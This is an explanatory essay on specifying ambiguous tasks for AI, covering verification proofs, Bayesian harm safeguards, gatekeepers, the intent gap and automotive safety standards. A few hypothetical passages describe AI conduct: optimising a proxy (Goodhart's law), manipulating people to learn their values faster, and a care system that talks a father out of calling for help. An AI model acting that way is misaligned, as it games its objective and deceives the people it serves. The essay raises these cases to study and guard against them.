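The rule about the braking car is at level 3. OpenAI's Model Spec, when another AI model uses it to grade responses, is roughly at level 2. The levels are ranked on the assumption that each kind of specification succeeds, so the ranking gives no reason to think level 7 is possible. In the father's case, a complete record of what people want would include both his wish to stay at home and his daughter's wish for him to be safe, but it would not determine which should prevail.

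Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that "harm" is vague.

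Their examples vary in the same way. For an AI that translates programs between languages, the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. For an AI that gives medical advice, it requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, which restates the goal without defining it. For a dying patient, "effective" might mean more time or less pain. The paper replies that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal, so the difficulty isn't unique to this approach. That is fair, but vagueness is a bigger problem for a proof than for a test, because a verifier needs a definition of harm, while a human tester can judge a particular answer without one.

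Dalrymple led a programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), but the programme has since changed course. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, confirmed in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers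 had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to trouble with specifications. Still, they move the programme towards software that people can specify precisely. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her list of open problems still includes how to find out what risks the affected people would accept, and how to combine their answers when they differ.

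### Specifying the whole system

Engineers can require a car to keep its distance from every object without defining "pedestrian". Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving its learned components without an exact specification. They ask what the specification could be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and suggest that engineers may not need one. For perception, this approach removes most of the ambiguity about cases like a child on a scooter or a mechanic under a van.

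Some of the ambiguity returns through the sensors. As Seshia and colleagues note, a property like minimum distance involves the sensors that the car uses to check it. If the camera software overlooks the mechanic's legs, the measured distance to the nearest object may look safe even as the car drives over them. To prove anything about the real distance, engineers must assume that the sensors detect every object and decide what counts as an object. Legs presumably count, while exhaust fumes and falling leaves do not. Seshia and colleagues think an approximate specification inferred from examples would be enough to find bugs when testing the recognition software. But a proof holds on the road only if the sensors do detect every object.

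A car could satisfy a rule to keep its distance from everything by never leaving the garage, so the specification also needs rules about making progress, obeying the law and not injuring the passengers. These rules can conflict. In their driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues use a "rulebook", in which some rules outrank others but engineers need not rank every pair. If the rules about squirrels and sudden braking are left unranked, engineers can prove that the car obeys the rulebook without anyone having decided whether it should brake for a squirrel. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a smaller set of core rules for a backup system that takes over when the car's surroundings no longer fit the world model.

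This strategy works for "pedestrian" because the word serves a clearer purpose, which is to avoid hitting people. The care assistant's advice has no comparable purpose. Its developer could specify the result for the whole family, such as minimising the father's falls, but that would favour the judges who put his safety first.

### Proving a stricter condition

Engineers can also prove a stronger condition than safety requires, if it is easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues call a specification conservative if meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, engineers who can't define which shapes on the road are people could require the car to stop for any solid object bigger than a shoebox. The car would also stop for some cardboard boxes, but the engineers wouldn't have to define which objects were people.

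The same approach works for disputed meanings. Let *Φ*₁, *Φ*₂, …, *Φ*ₖ be all the admissible readings of a specification. A condition *Ψ* is conservative for every one of them if

*Ψ* ⇒ *Φ*₁ ∧ *Φ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *Φ*ₖ

where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". A proof that a system satisfies *Ψ* then shows that its outputs are right on every reading. They all belong to the share *a*, and the contested share *c* is zero. Nobody has to find out which reading is correct, or whether any of them is.

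Such a condition may leave the system little to do. One of the paper's examples is a requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Giving advice would be hard under that rule, since advice is meant to influence someone.

Sometimes no condition works. Suppose some judges think a good assistant must urge the daughter to act whenever her father is in serious danger, and others think it must never urge her to override his wishes if he is competent. If he is competent, in serious danger and wants to stay, and moving him is the only way to protect him, every response is wrong on one reading or the other, including silence, which the first group would count as a failure.

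In practice, developers often settle for a proxy, something easy to measure that usually accompanies what they care about. An output can satisfy a proxy and still do harm, so a proxy doesn't offer the protection of a conservative condition. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. If a developer rewarded the assistant for reducing falls, it might recommend a care home to every family that asked, and a proof that it reduced falls would still be correct.

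Narrow rules avoid some of these problems, because an incomplete specification can still support a complete proof of the part it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Once biologists have fixed the list of forbidden sequences, each request either matches it or doesn't. The proof would hold even though nobody has defined "dangerous", but it would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

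### Letting a neural network define the words

Many concepts are easier to teach with examples than to define. At level 4, engineers write a formula such as "if an object is a pedestrian, the car stays 2 metres away from it", and train a neural network to identify pedestrians. The verifier counts an object as a pedestrian if the network classifies it as one, and can then prove that the car stays 2 metres away from every such object.

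If the network fails to recognise the mechanic's legs, the car can run over them without violating the formula. This is an ordinary error that better training might correct. The child on the scooter is a different problem, because the network will classify the child one way or the other even if the people who labelled its training pictures disagreed about scooters. The formula looks precise because it gives a definite result for every object, but the ambiguity has only moved into the labels.

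Optimisation makes both problems worse. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification may need to be very accurate to stay reliable when a system plans well, because the system may end up in exactly the situations where the learned concept differs from the human one. They also consider learning the whole specification from people's choices (reward learning), but caution that more than one objective usually fits even unlimited data.

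### Keeping several meanings of harm

A developer could keep all the plausible meanings of a specification and give each a probability, instead of settling on one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a safeguard of this kind. It gives the example of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could approve a harmful action if the correct member is in the minority. But if even the most pessimistic member thinks the action is safe enough, the correct member must think so too.

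Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method also weighs them. Let *D* be the data so far and *τ* a theory of how the world works. *P*(*τ* | *D*) is the probability of the theory given the data, and each theory assigns some probability of harm to a proposed action. The simplest version looks for the theory with the largest product of these two numbers, which favors plausible theories that assign a high probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory assigns. The proof requires independent observations, but an AI that acts in the world affects what it observes next.

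A second version drops that requirement. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory that has at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It allows an action only if the risk is low enough under every remaining theory. Let *P*(*τ**) be the probability of the true theory before any data arrived. If *α* is smaller than *δ* × *P*(*τ**), then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk under any remaining theory. For example, if the true theory began with a probability of 1% and the developer wants 90% confidence, *α* must be below 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the safeguard has to take some very improbable theories into account.

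Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward this caution sacrifices in a simple game. An agent chose among ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns, learning from the payouts which features of an arm were valuable. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. Over 10,000 games, a safeguard with *α* close to 0 blocked almost every move, so there were few explosions but little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler safeguard that averaged the theories' predictions. However, the experiment concerns uncertainty about facts, because harm was exactly defined and known to all.

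The paper assumes that the same probabilities can represent ambiguity in the word "harm". In the father's case, overriding his wish is a serious harm on reading *A* of the word, and an avoidable injury is a serious harm on reading *B*. The table gives invented probabilities of harm for each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Reading *A* | Reading *B* | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a care home | 90% | 10% | 90% |
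| Stay at home | 10% | 80% | 80% |

A safeguard that keeps both readings and rejects any risk above 20% would block both recommendations. Learning more about the father would not help it choose between the readings if both predict the same observations. Bayes' rule shows why:

*P*(*A* | *D*) / *P*(*B* | *D*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(*D* | *A*) / *P*(*D* | *B*)]

When the two readings predict the data equally well, the last fraction equals 1, and the balance between them stays where the developer first set it. Bengio and colleagues discuss a case in which one theory tracks when harm occurs and another tracks when someone records that it occurred. As long as the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory. In the father's case, a developer could distinguish the readings by collecting people's verdicts on what is harmful, but those verdicts would show what those people call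 harm.

The starting probabilities therefore matter a great deal. Suppose *A* and *B* are the only readings, the developer gives *A* a probability of 1%, and *α* is 0.05. By choosing those two numbers, the developer has ruled out *A* as an admissible reading, and the safeguard will ignore *A* however much data it gathers.

The guarantee also assumes that one of the theories is true. If the ambiguity is task-inherent and there is no fact about which reading is correct, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, but trusting the most pessimistic theory is still useful. If the safeguard keeps every admissible reading and the risk estimate for each is right, any action it accepts has a low risk of harm on all of them. The safeguard could let the assistant give uncontested answers and stop it when the readings conflict. Bengio and colleagues leave two large problems open: how to turn an ordinary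 sentence about harm into a distribution over formal readings, and how to keep the safeguard from blocking too much.

### The intent gap

AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce, so the specification is now the bottleneck. For example, Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The original library could serve as the specification, but a new program usually has no comparable reference to match.

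Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. In his example, a user asks an AI for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it might remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Either meaning is easy to formalise; the second, for instance, requires the output to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the input. A verifier could prove a program correct under either definition, but it could not determine which one the user meant.

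Lahiri advocates two measures to help users validate a specification, neither of which requires a finished program. Both use tests, each consisting of an input and a correct output. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is measured as the fraction of wrong outputs, created by altering the correct ones, that it rejects.

A specification that GPT-4 wrote shows why both matter. The program was supposed to find the elements that two lists have in common. The specification required that the result contain no repeats, and that

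*x* is in the result ⇒ *x* is in both lists

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list contains no *x* that could break the rule. The implication has to run both ways, so that every shared element must also appear in the result:

*x* is in the result ⇔ *x* is in both lists

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 5], the correct output is [2, 3]. The one-way specification is sound on this test because it accepts that output. It rejects the wrong outputs [2, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 3] but accepts [2] and [], which are also wrong, so its completeness is 50%. The two-way version rejects all four wrong outputs. Across the full evaluation, Lahiri's automated measures exposed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

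Specifications can also be useful before they are complete. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught about one in eight of several hundred real bugs from large Java projects. A more ambitious system, 3DGen, turned informal standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications and verified parsers. These formats were evidently more tractable than PDF, where the written standard and the software had diverged.

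Both measures depend on someone knowing the correct outputs. If two users want different things from "remove duplicates", one will give [1, 2, 3, 4] as the correct output and the other [1, 3, 4]. A specification that accepts only one of these is unsound for the other user. One that accepts both is sound for each user but less complete, because it also accepts an output that user considers wrong. When there is only one user, a tool can ask which output they want, as Lahiri's description of TiCoder shows. With two users, such as the daughter and her father, each may answer without hesitation and still disagree with the other.

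### Leaving human values out

In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who specialises in formal verification, argues that developers who want AI to regenerate large programs should write specifications in unambiguous formal languages instead of natural language. Some readers objected that such a language would be just another programming language. Even if it were much simpler, it would remove only the doubt caused by ambiguity, since a user could still write a precise but wrong rule for handling duplicates.

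Chlipala argued in 2026 that including human values in an AI's specification would itself be a large risk. Complex specifications lead to complex programs and complex proofs, and mistakes can go unnoticed in all three. A specification with 20 separate concerns has 190 pairs that might interact, and the proof may have to deal with each pair. Chlipala compares humans to an old, complicated computer system that engineers must work with even though nobody designed it to be understood. He doesn't think telling an AI to learn our values first would avoid the problem, because the AI might manipulate people to learn faster, and a rule against manipulation would already have to contain some of those values.

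His remedy, explained in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, comes from verifying several layers of a computer together. Suppose a program reads the 101st item of a list that has only 100. The programmer may have assumed that this returns a harmless default value. The compiler's developers may have assumed that no correct program would do it, and so let the compiler do anything afterwards, including deleting the program's safety checks. If two teams verify the program and the compiler separately, using different specifications of the programming language, both proofs can succeed and the compiled program can still fail.

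A single proof about the whole system would expose this conflict, because the program's proof would rely on a false assumption about the compiler. Chlipala has helped build an internet-connected light bulb with a unified proof of all its digital parts, from the application down to the processor. To check the main guarantee, a sceptic only needs to read the specifications at the top and the bottom. Those in the middle, which may be far longer, are just steps in the proof. Chlipala hopes that AI could work the same way. An AI might build elaborate models of people to achieve some goal, and a proof could show that the models were good enough for that goal, without the top specification having to mention people.

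The proof only catches errors that affect the top-level goal. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* acknowledges that the middle specifications may still have serious flaws in respects the main theorem doesn't track. This hardly matters for a light bulb, because people want little from it beyond correct responses to commands. But if the goal omits people, the proof could hold despite any mistake about them that doesn't interfere with achieving it. Suppose a home-care system's goal is to minimise emergency calls from the house. It might understand the father's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge to talk him out of calling for help.

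Chlipala could reply that this is a bad goal, and that a better one would lead the system to treat people well. He does require the result to satisfy people's informal expectations. But somebody would have to judge whether a proposed goal does so before anyone relied on it, and the judges who disagree about the father would still disagree about him when judging the goal. Some might reject a goal under which the system moved him, while others might reject one under which it let him stay.

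## How do requirements engineers assure a task they cannot fully specify?

Requirements engineers, who work within software engineering, judge whether a goal is the right one. They find out what people want from a system and turn it into instructions precise enough for programmers to follow. They have long done this for lifts and aircraft controls, and more recently for cars that use machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

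### From the world to the machine

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed an influential scheme for this in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basics such as what a requirement means. They concluded that requirements are entirely about the environment, the part of the world around the machine.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates the scheme with a lift. The customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. This is the requirement, and it concerns the world. The machine, a computer with its program, can only switch the motor and read the sensors in the shaft. A machine specification describes what it must do with the events it can sense or control. Domain knowledge connects the two, and consists of facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does.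 The engineers have succeeded when

domain knowledge, machine specification ⊢ requirement

where ⊢ means that the requirement follows logically from the other two, without any further facts about the world.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels 8 inches after the motor stops. A machine that stops the motor as soon as the sensor switches on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car travelled 10 inches after the motor stopped, it would stop 1.75 inches too high. The program would still meet its specification, but the lift would fail its requirement because the domain knowledge about its stopping distance was false.

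Some requirements are clear, but no program can meet them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift can't tell its passengers apart, so no machine specification would satisfy this requirement.

The scheme also needs basic terms that people can apply reliably. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions taken from Zave and Jackson, calls the informal description of such a term a designation. Jackson warns that a convenient word may make a poor basic term. Airline staff talk about flights all day, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. It can also be unclear whether one car has hit another, but it is clear whether someone has hit a key, because engineers designed keyboards that way.

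Now suppose a car is required not to hit pedestrians. Its computer receives only pixels and radar returns, so the domain knowledge would have to include a statement of the form "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the pixels form a pattern of this kind". Nobody can write that statement, so the scheme fails even for an adult crossing an empty road in daylight, whom everyone would call a pedestrian. Ambiguity about who counts as a pedestrian is a further problem, but it affects far fewer cases.

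### Programs that change the world they serve

Meir Lehman, who studied how software changes over time, divided programs by what makes them acceptable. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, call a program S-type if it only has to satisfy a formal specification, as a sorting program does. An E-type program addresses a problem or activity in the real world and is acceptable only if people are satisfied with its results. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper of the same name, explains that an E-type program becomes part of the world it models and can change that world. For example, if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, more of them may step into the road without looking, and the developers' assumptions about pedestrians will no longer hold.

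Lehman and Ramil infer that nobody can guarantee satisfactory results from an E-type program, because the real world has countless properties and the program rests on an assumption about every one its developers left out. Their examples include particle accelerator control software whose developers ignored the moon's pull, and programs that stored years as two digits. The limit is real, but ambiguity does not cause it, since the accelerator's engineers could know exactly what they wanted and still overlook the moon.

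In the 1980 paper, Lehman also asserted that engineers can always divide an E-type program into modules until each one is S-type. This works well for a payroll system, because the module that calculates tax can have an exact definition at any given time, even though tax law may change every year. Pedestrian detection is a harder case, because dividing the task does not obviously produce parts that are easier to define.

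### Why a training set is not a specification

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reports an argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that functions that perceive the world may not be completely specifiable. A car has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and evidence suggests that rules capture these only partly and that people also need examples. Developers therefore train a neural network on labelled pictures, and may be tempted to treat the pictures as the specification.

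Salay and Czarnecki reject this. A specification covers cases that nobody has written down. The rule that every neighbouring pair must be in order applies to every possible list of numbers, but a million labelled pictures give the answer only for those million pictures. The collection may also be unrepresentative, contain too few dangerous situations because these are rare, or become outdated as the streets change. Training doesn't count as verification either, since a network that reproduces its training labels has only matched the examples it was trained on. The labels can also hide ambiguity, as with the child on a scooter.

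Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and use machine learning for the rest. They give two conditions for a pedestrian detector:

standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head ⇒ pedestrian

pedestrian ⇒ less than 8 feet tall

The first condition identifies definite pedestrians, and the second rules out definite non-pedestrians. Neither settles whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, though people have no doubt about it, so a specification can be incomplete without being ambiguous. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the conditions hold with high likelihood. For instance, a mannequin meets the first condition but isn't a pedestrian, so they suggest adding context, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window.

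They also point out that the first condition defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which are just as hard to define in pixels. They call this the grounding problem. This problem counts against Lehman's claim about modules, because the parts of this task are no easier to specify than the whole. Modelling the body as a jointed wire frame helps, since people can understand the model and a computer can compare it with a picture, but engineers still have to train part of it from examples.

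Another kind of partial specification avoids the definition altogether. Let *F*(*I*) be the detector's answer for a picture *I*, and let *g* be a change that should make no difference, such as moving everything one pixel to the right. The requirement is

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

for every picture. Engineers can check this without knowing who counts as a pedestrian, and can write similar rules for snow, lighting or season. But a detector that always answered "no" would pass every such test, so these rules can expose faults without establishing that the answers are right.

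### The semantic gap and its causes

The gap between pixels and people is one instance of what Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call a semantic gap in *Mind the Gaps*. They write that such a gap arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. They give three root causes, which involve ambiguity to very different degrees.

One reason a task cannot be fully specified is that the system operates somewhere complex and unpredictable. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which a car's sensors find a similar area of free road. In one, the car is on a motorway beside a traffic jam and can use the space. In the other, a school has just finished for the day, a bus is waiting and children may run out between parked cars, so even the legal speed may be too fast. Whether it is a holiday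 may also matter. Few people would dispute that such details matter, but nobody can list them all in advance.

The system's own complexity is another cause. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. This behaviour is unwanted under any reading of the specification. With machine learning, engineers don't have to write the rules for recognising people, but they must show that what the network has learned matches what they intended.

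Ambiguity matters most in the third cause, the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Drivers have always interpreted vague rules and made ethical judgements on the road without having to write down their answers beforehand. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that society may accept an accountable professional interpreting a loosely worded limit on risk, but that once a machine takes over, developers must interpret it at the design stage. Drivers already disagreed about whether to brake for squirrels, for example, but automation replaces their thousands of separate decisions with one policy for a whole fleet, which somebody has to choose and defend.

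Burton and colleagues describe ways to narrow the gap by requiring less of the system. A car may drive itself only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, or only inside a mapped part of a city. A human driver may have to stay ready to take over. These restrictions rule out many unforeseen situations but make the car less useful. They remove ambiguity only if the contested cases fall outside what the car is permitted to do.

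### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, deals with harm caused by malfunctions. Developers identify hazards, set safety goals and refine these into ever more detailed requirements, checking each stage against the one before. As Salay and Czarnecki explain, this process assumes that the safety requirements for each component are complete.

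Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of the standard's recommended software methods remain usable when that assumption fails, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if people can interpret the program's inner workings. With a specification but a program nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a specification nor interpretable inner workings. They would therefore amend the standard to require the strongest possible partial specification and explicit requirements for the data, such as better coverage of riskier situations.

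A car can also cause harm when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such harm and distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. Suppose a car brakes too late for a person in a wheelchair. This is a specification insufficiency if the developers never thought to include wheelchair users, and a performance insufficiency if they did but the network fails to detect them in heavy rain.

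Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) counts as specification insufficiencies both situations that developers failed to describe and disputes between stakeholders over how much risk is acceptable. These need different remedies, because experience on the road will reveal situations that developers missed but won't settle a dispute about how much danger a cyclist should bear for the sake of the passengers. An engineer who reports a drop in specification insufficiencies may have reduced only the omissions.

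ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448, which suits machine learning because the danger often comes from inaccuracies in the trained model rather than a fault while it runs. AMLAS, from the University of York, gives more detailed guidance on one machine-learning component at a time. It has six stages, from deciding what the component must contribute to the system's safety to deploying it, and provides a template for the safety argument at each stage.

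For an ambiguous task, the most useful stage is the one where developers translate a real-world concept into requirements for the model. They have to justify this translation in writing, then validate it by expert review or by simulating a system that meets the requirements. A critic can see where "pedestrian" became a rule about pixels and object to that step. But the argument for the component rests on an explicit assumption that the safety requirements handed down to it are correct. AMLAS leaves the case for those requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system, so the process does not remove any ambiguity in them.

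### Where numbers stop

Engineers rarely expect a learned component to be right every time. Burton and Herd therefore state their safety condition as a probability. Let *A* be the assumptions about the car's surroundings, such as the types of road and weather, and *G* the guarantee that the component should provide. The component is acceptably safe if

*P*(*G* | *A*) ≥ *r*

where *P*(*G* | *A*) is the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do, and *r* is the success rate that society or a regulator demands. Estimating that probability involves several kinds of uncertainty, which Burton and Herd sort into four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in this table are invented.

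| Level | Source of doubt | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Random noise changes some pixels |
| 2 | Limited confidence in an estimate | The detector found 9,900 of 10,000 test pedestrians, or 99% give or take 0.2 points |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | All the test pictures show dry weather |
| 4 | Unknown structure | Nobody can list the features of streets and people that matter |

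Ordinary statistics works at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, engineers may still assign subjective probabilities, for instance to rain making the detector much worse. At level 4, according to Burton and Herd, engineers can no longer make reliable quantitative statements and must depend on qualitative judgement. Doubt at the higher levels also undermines the precise figures at the lower ones. The "give or take 0.2 points" measures how well 10,000 pictures represent the supply they came from, but not how well that supply represents the road.

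Burton and Herd put an incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian at level 4. That seems right for a case nobody has thought of, such as a mechanic lying under a van, because nobody can calculate its effect. It seems wrong for the child on a scooter, because engineers who know that the open question is whether scooter riders count can score the detector both ways. They might find that it succeeds in 99.0% of cases on one reading and 98.6% on the other. If the required rate is 98%, the detector passes either way, and if it is 98.8%, the result depends on the reading. Such success rates lose their meaning only when nobody can list the readings or the situations.

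For the pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, which specifies the whole system's behaviour. They also suggest making tighter assumptions about the surroundings and continuing to collect evidence after the car is in use.

### Tolerances and definitions

Developers who can't define a pedestrian can still say how precisely the car must locate one. One example in AMLAS limits the size of the bounding box, the rectangle that a detector draws around a person in a picture. Every box must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Other examples require a position accurate to within 5 pixels, or a person located to within 50 centimetres.

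These rules are clear once someone has decided that there is a pedestrian and where the person's edges are. The mechanic under the van makes both decisions difficult, because most of his body is hidden. Hawkins and colleagues recognise that developers have to say how to label partly hidden people, and suggest recording a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway. This convention is well chosen, since a car would probably hit that point first, and it works because everyone agrees on what the measurement is for.

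In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) use a "perception triangle" to connect a concept, the real situations it applies to, and the data that sensors record from those situations. People define the concept by relating it to situations, while the car must get from a situation to the concept through the sensor data.

They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. By this definition, the mechanic is a pedestrian if his legs are in the road. The definition doesn't settle whether the child on a scooter is one, because "rider" is no clearer than "pedestrian".

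Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty in a learned detector:

- stakeholders may interpret the concept differently;
- the training and test situations may not cover the concept;
- darkness, distance or other objects may hide what matters in a scene;
- the sensors may record too little information;
- labellers may disagree or make mistakes;
- nobody can be sure what the model has learned;
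- conditions on the road may differ from those in training.

Only the first, which Czarnecki and Salay call conceptual uncertainty, is ambiguity in the specification. It also contributes to some of the others, because developers who are unsure about the concept don't know which situations to collect, and labellers who interpret it differently give different labels. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring conceptual uncertainty through expert review or disagreement among labellers. Disagreement needs careful interpretation, since labellers may also disagree because a picture is dark or one of them clicked the wrong button.

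### People as the standard

Engineers can use human performance as the reference when nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. AMLAS suggests that developers of a cancer-screening system set acceptable error rates based partly on what human experts achieve on the same task, and on how closely a clinician will check the results. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) applies a similar idea to machine vision.

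Such a requirement can set the limits that rules about snow or lighting lack. Engineers could add artificial fog to pictures until most people no longer recognised the figures in them, then require the detector to keep working up to that point. They would not have to define a person or guess how much fog is reasonable.

The method works best when people disagree only about what they can't see clearly. People may see the child on a scooter perfectly well and still disagree about whether the word applies. Using their judgments as the reference would reproduce that disagreement, and taking a majority vote would hide it. A human standard can also be too low. If radar can detect a person in fog that people can't see through, a standard of "as good as a human" gives the manufacturer no reason to use radar.

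This difficulty is worse for an assistant that advises on care. A developer could require its advice to be as good as an experienced social worker's. But social workers may disagree about the father's case too, so the developer would have to choose which social workers to use as the standard.

### Rules for accepting risk

Regulators can also judge a system by its overall results, without deciding what it should have done on each occasion. AMLAS lists several sources for such acceptance criteria, including existing standards, the views of experts and users, and comparison with the system already in use. A criterion based on comparison might require self-driving cars to cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. Regulators could apply it without deciding whether a car should have braked for a particular squirrel.

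But "no worse than before" can itself be read in several ways. Suppose human drivers in some area kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but more pedestrians would die. The self-driving cars would meet the standard if it applies to total deaths, but not if it applies to each group separately. More accurate figures would not help to choose between these readings.

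It also matters which drivers the cars have to match. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark. This excludes drunk drivers, but people can still disagree about how much care the benchmark requires. The government published a draft of the Act's safety principles on 17 June 2026, as Insurance Times reported in *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles, transparency is what will build trust* (2026).

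Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, says governments represent society's expectations about acceptable risk when they make standards and regulations. These rules give manufacturers a definite threshold to meet but, like a developer's decree, do not end the disagreement.

### How far a car would have to drive

Even a perfectly clear threshold can be very hard to test. Let *p* be the probability of a fatal crash in any one mile, and suppose that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is

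(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

To show with 95% confidence that its rate of fatal crashes per mile is below *p*, a self-driving fleet must drive *n* miles without one, where *n* is large enough that a fleet with rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that the fleet is safer than they are would take about 300 million miles, or ten years for a thousand cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year. If one fatal crash occurred, the required distance would rise to about 470 million miles. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers would take 3 billion miles without a fatal crash.

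A large commercial fleet can cover such distances, but only once the cars are already on public roads. The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. After a substantial update, the earlier miles may no longer count, and miles on dry American motorways provide little evidence about driving in a snowy European town. Burton and Herd similarly argue that any estimated failure rate depends on how often dangerous conditions occur, which nobody knows exactly for a complex environment.

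None of these difficulties comes from ambiguity, since people rarely disagree about whether someone has died. Engineers can reduce the test distance needed by also counting near misses and hard braking, which are more common than deaths. They then have to decide what counts as a near miss and argue that fewer near misses mean fewer deaths, so they get more data but a less clear measure.

### How much of the doubt comes from ambiguity?

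Several of these researchers expect some doubt to remain whatever engineers do. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, compare the assurance of autonomous AI systems with the integrity that engineers achieve for conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse why safety arguments for AI are uncertain and identify extensions to the usual methods that, combined in one framework, may partly reduce the gaps. Lehman and Ramil wrote more bluntly that uncertainty about the results of any E-type program is inescapable.

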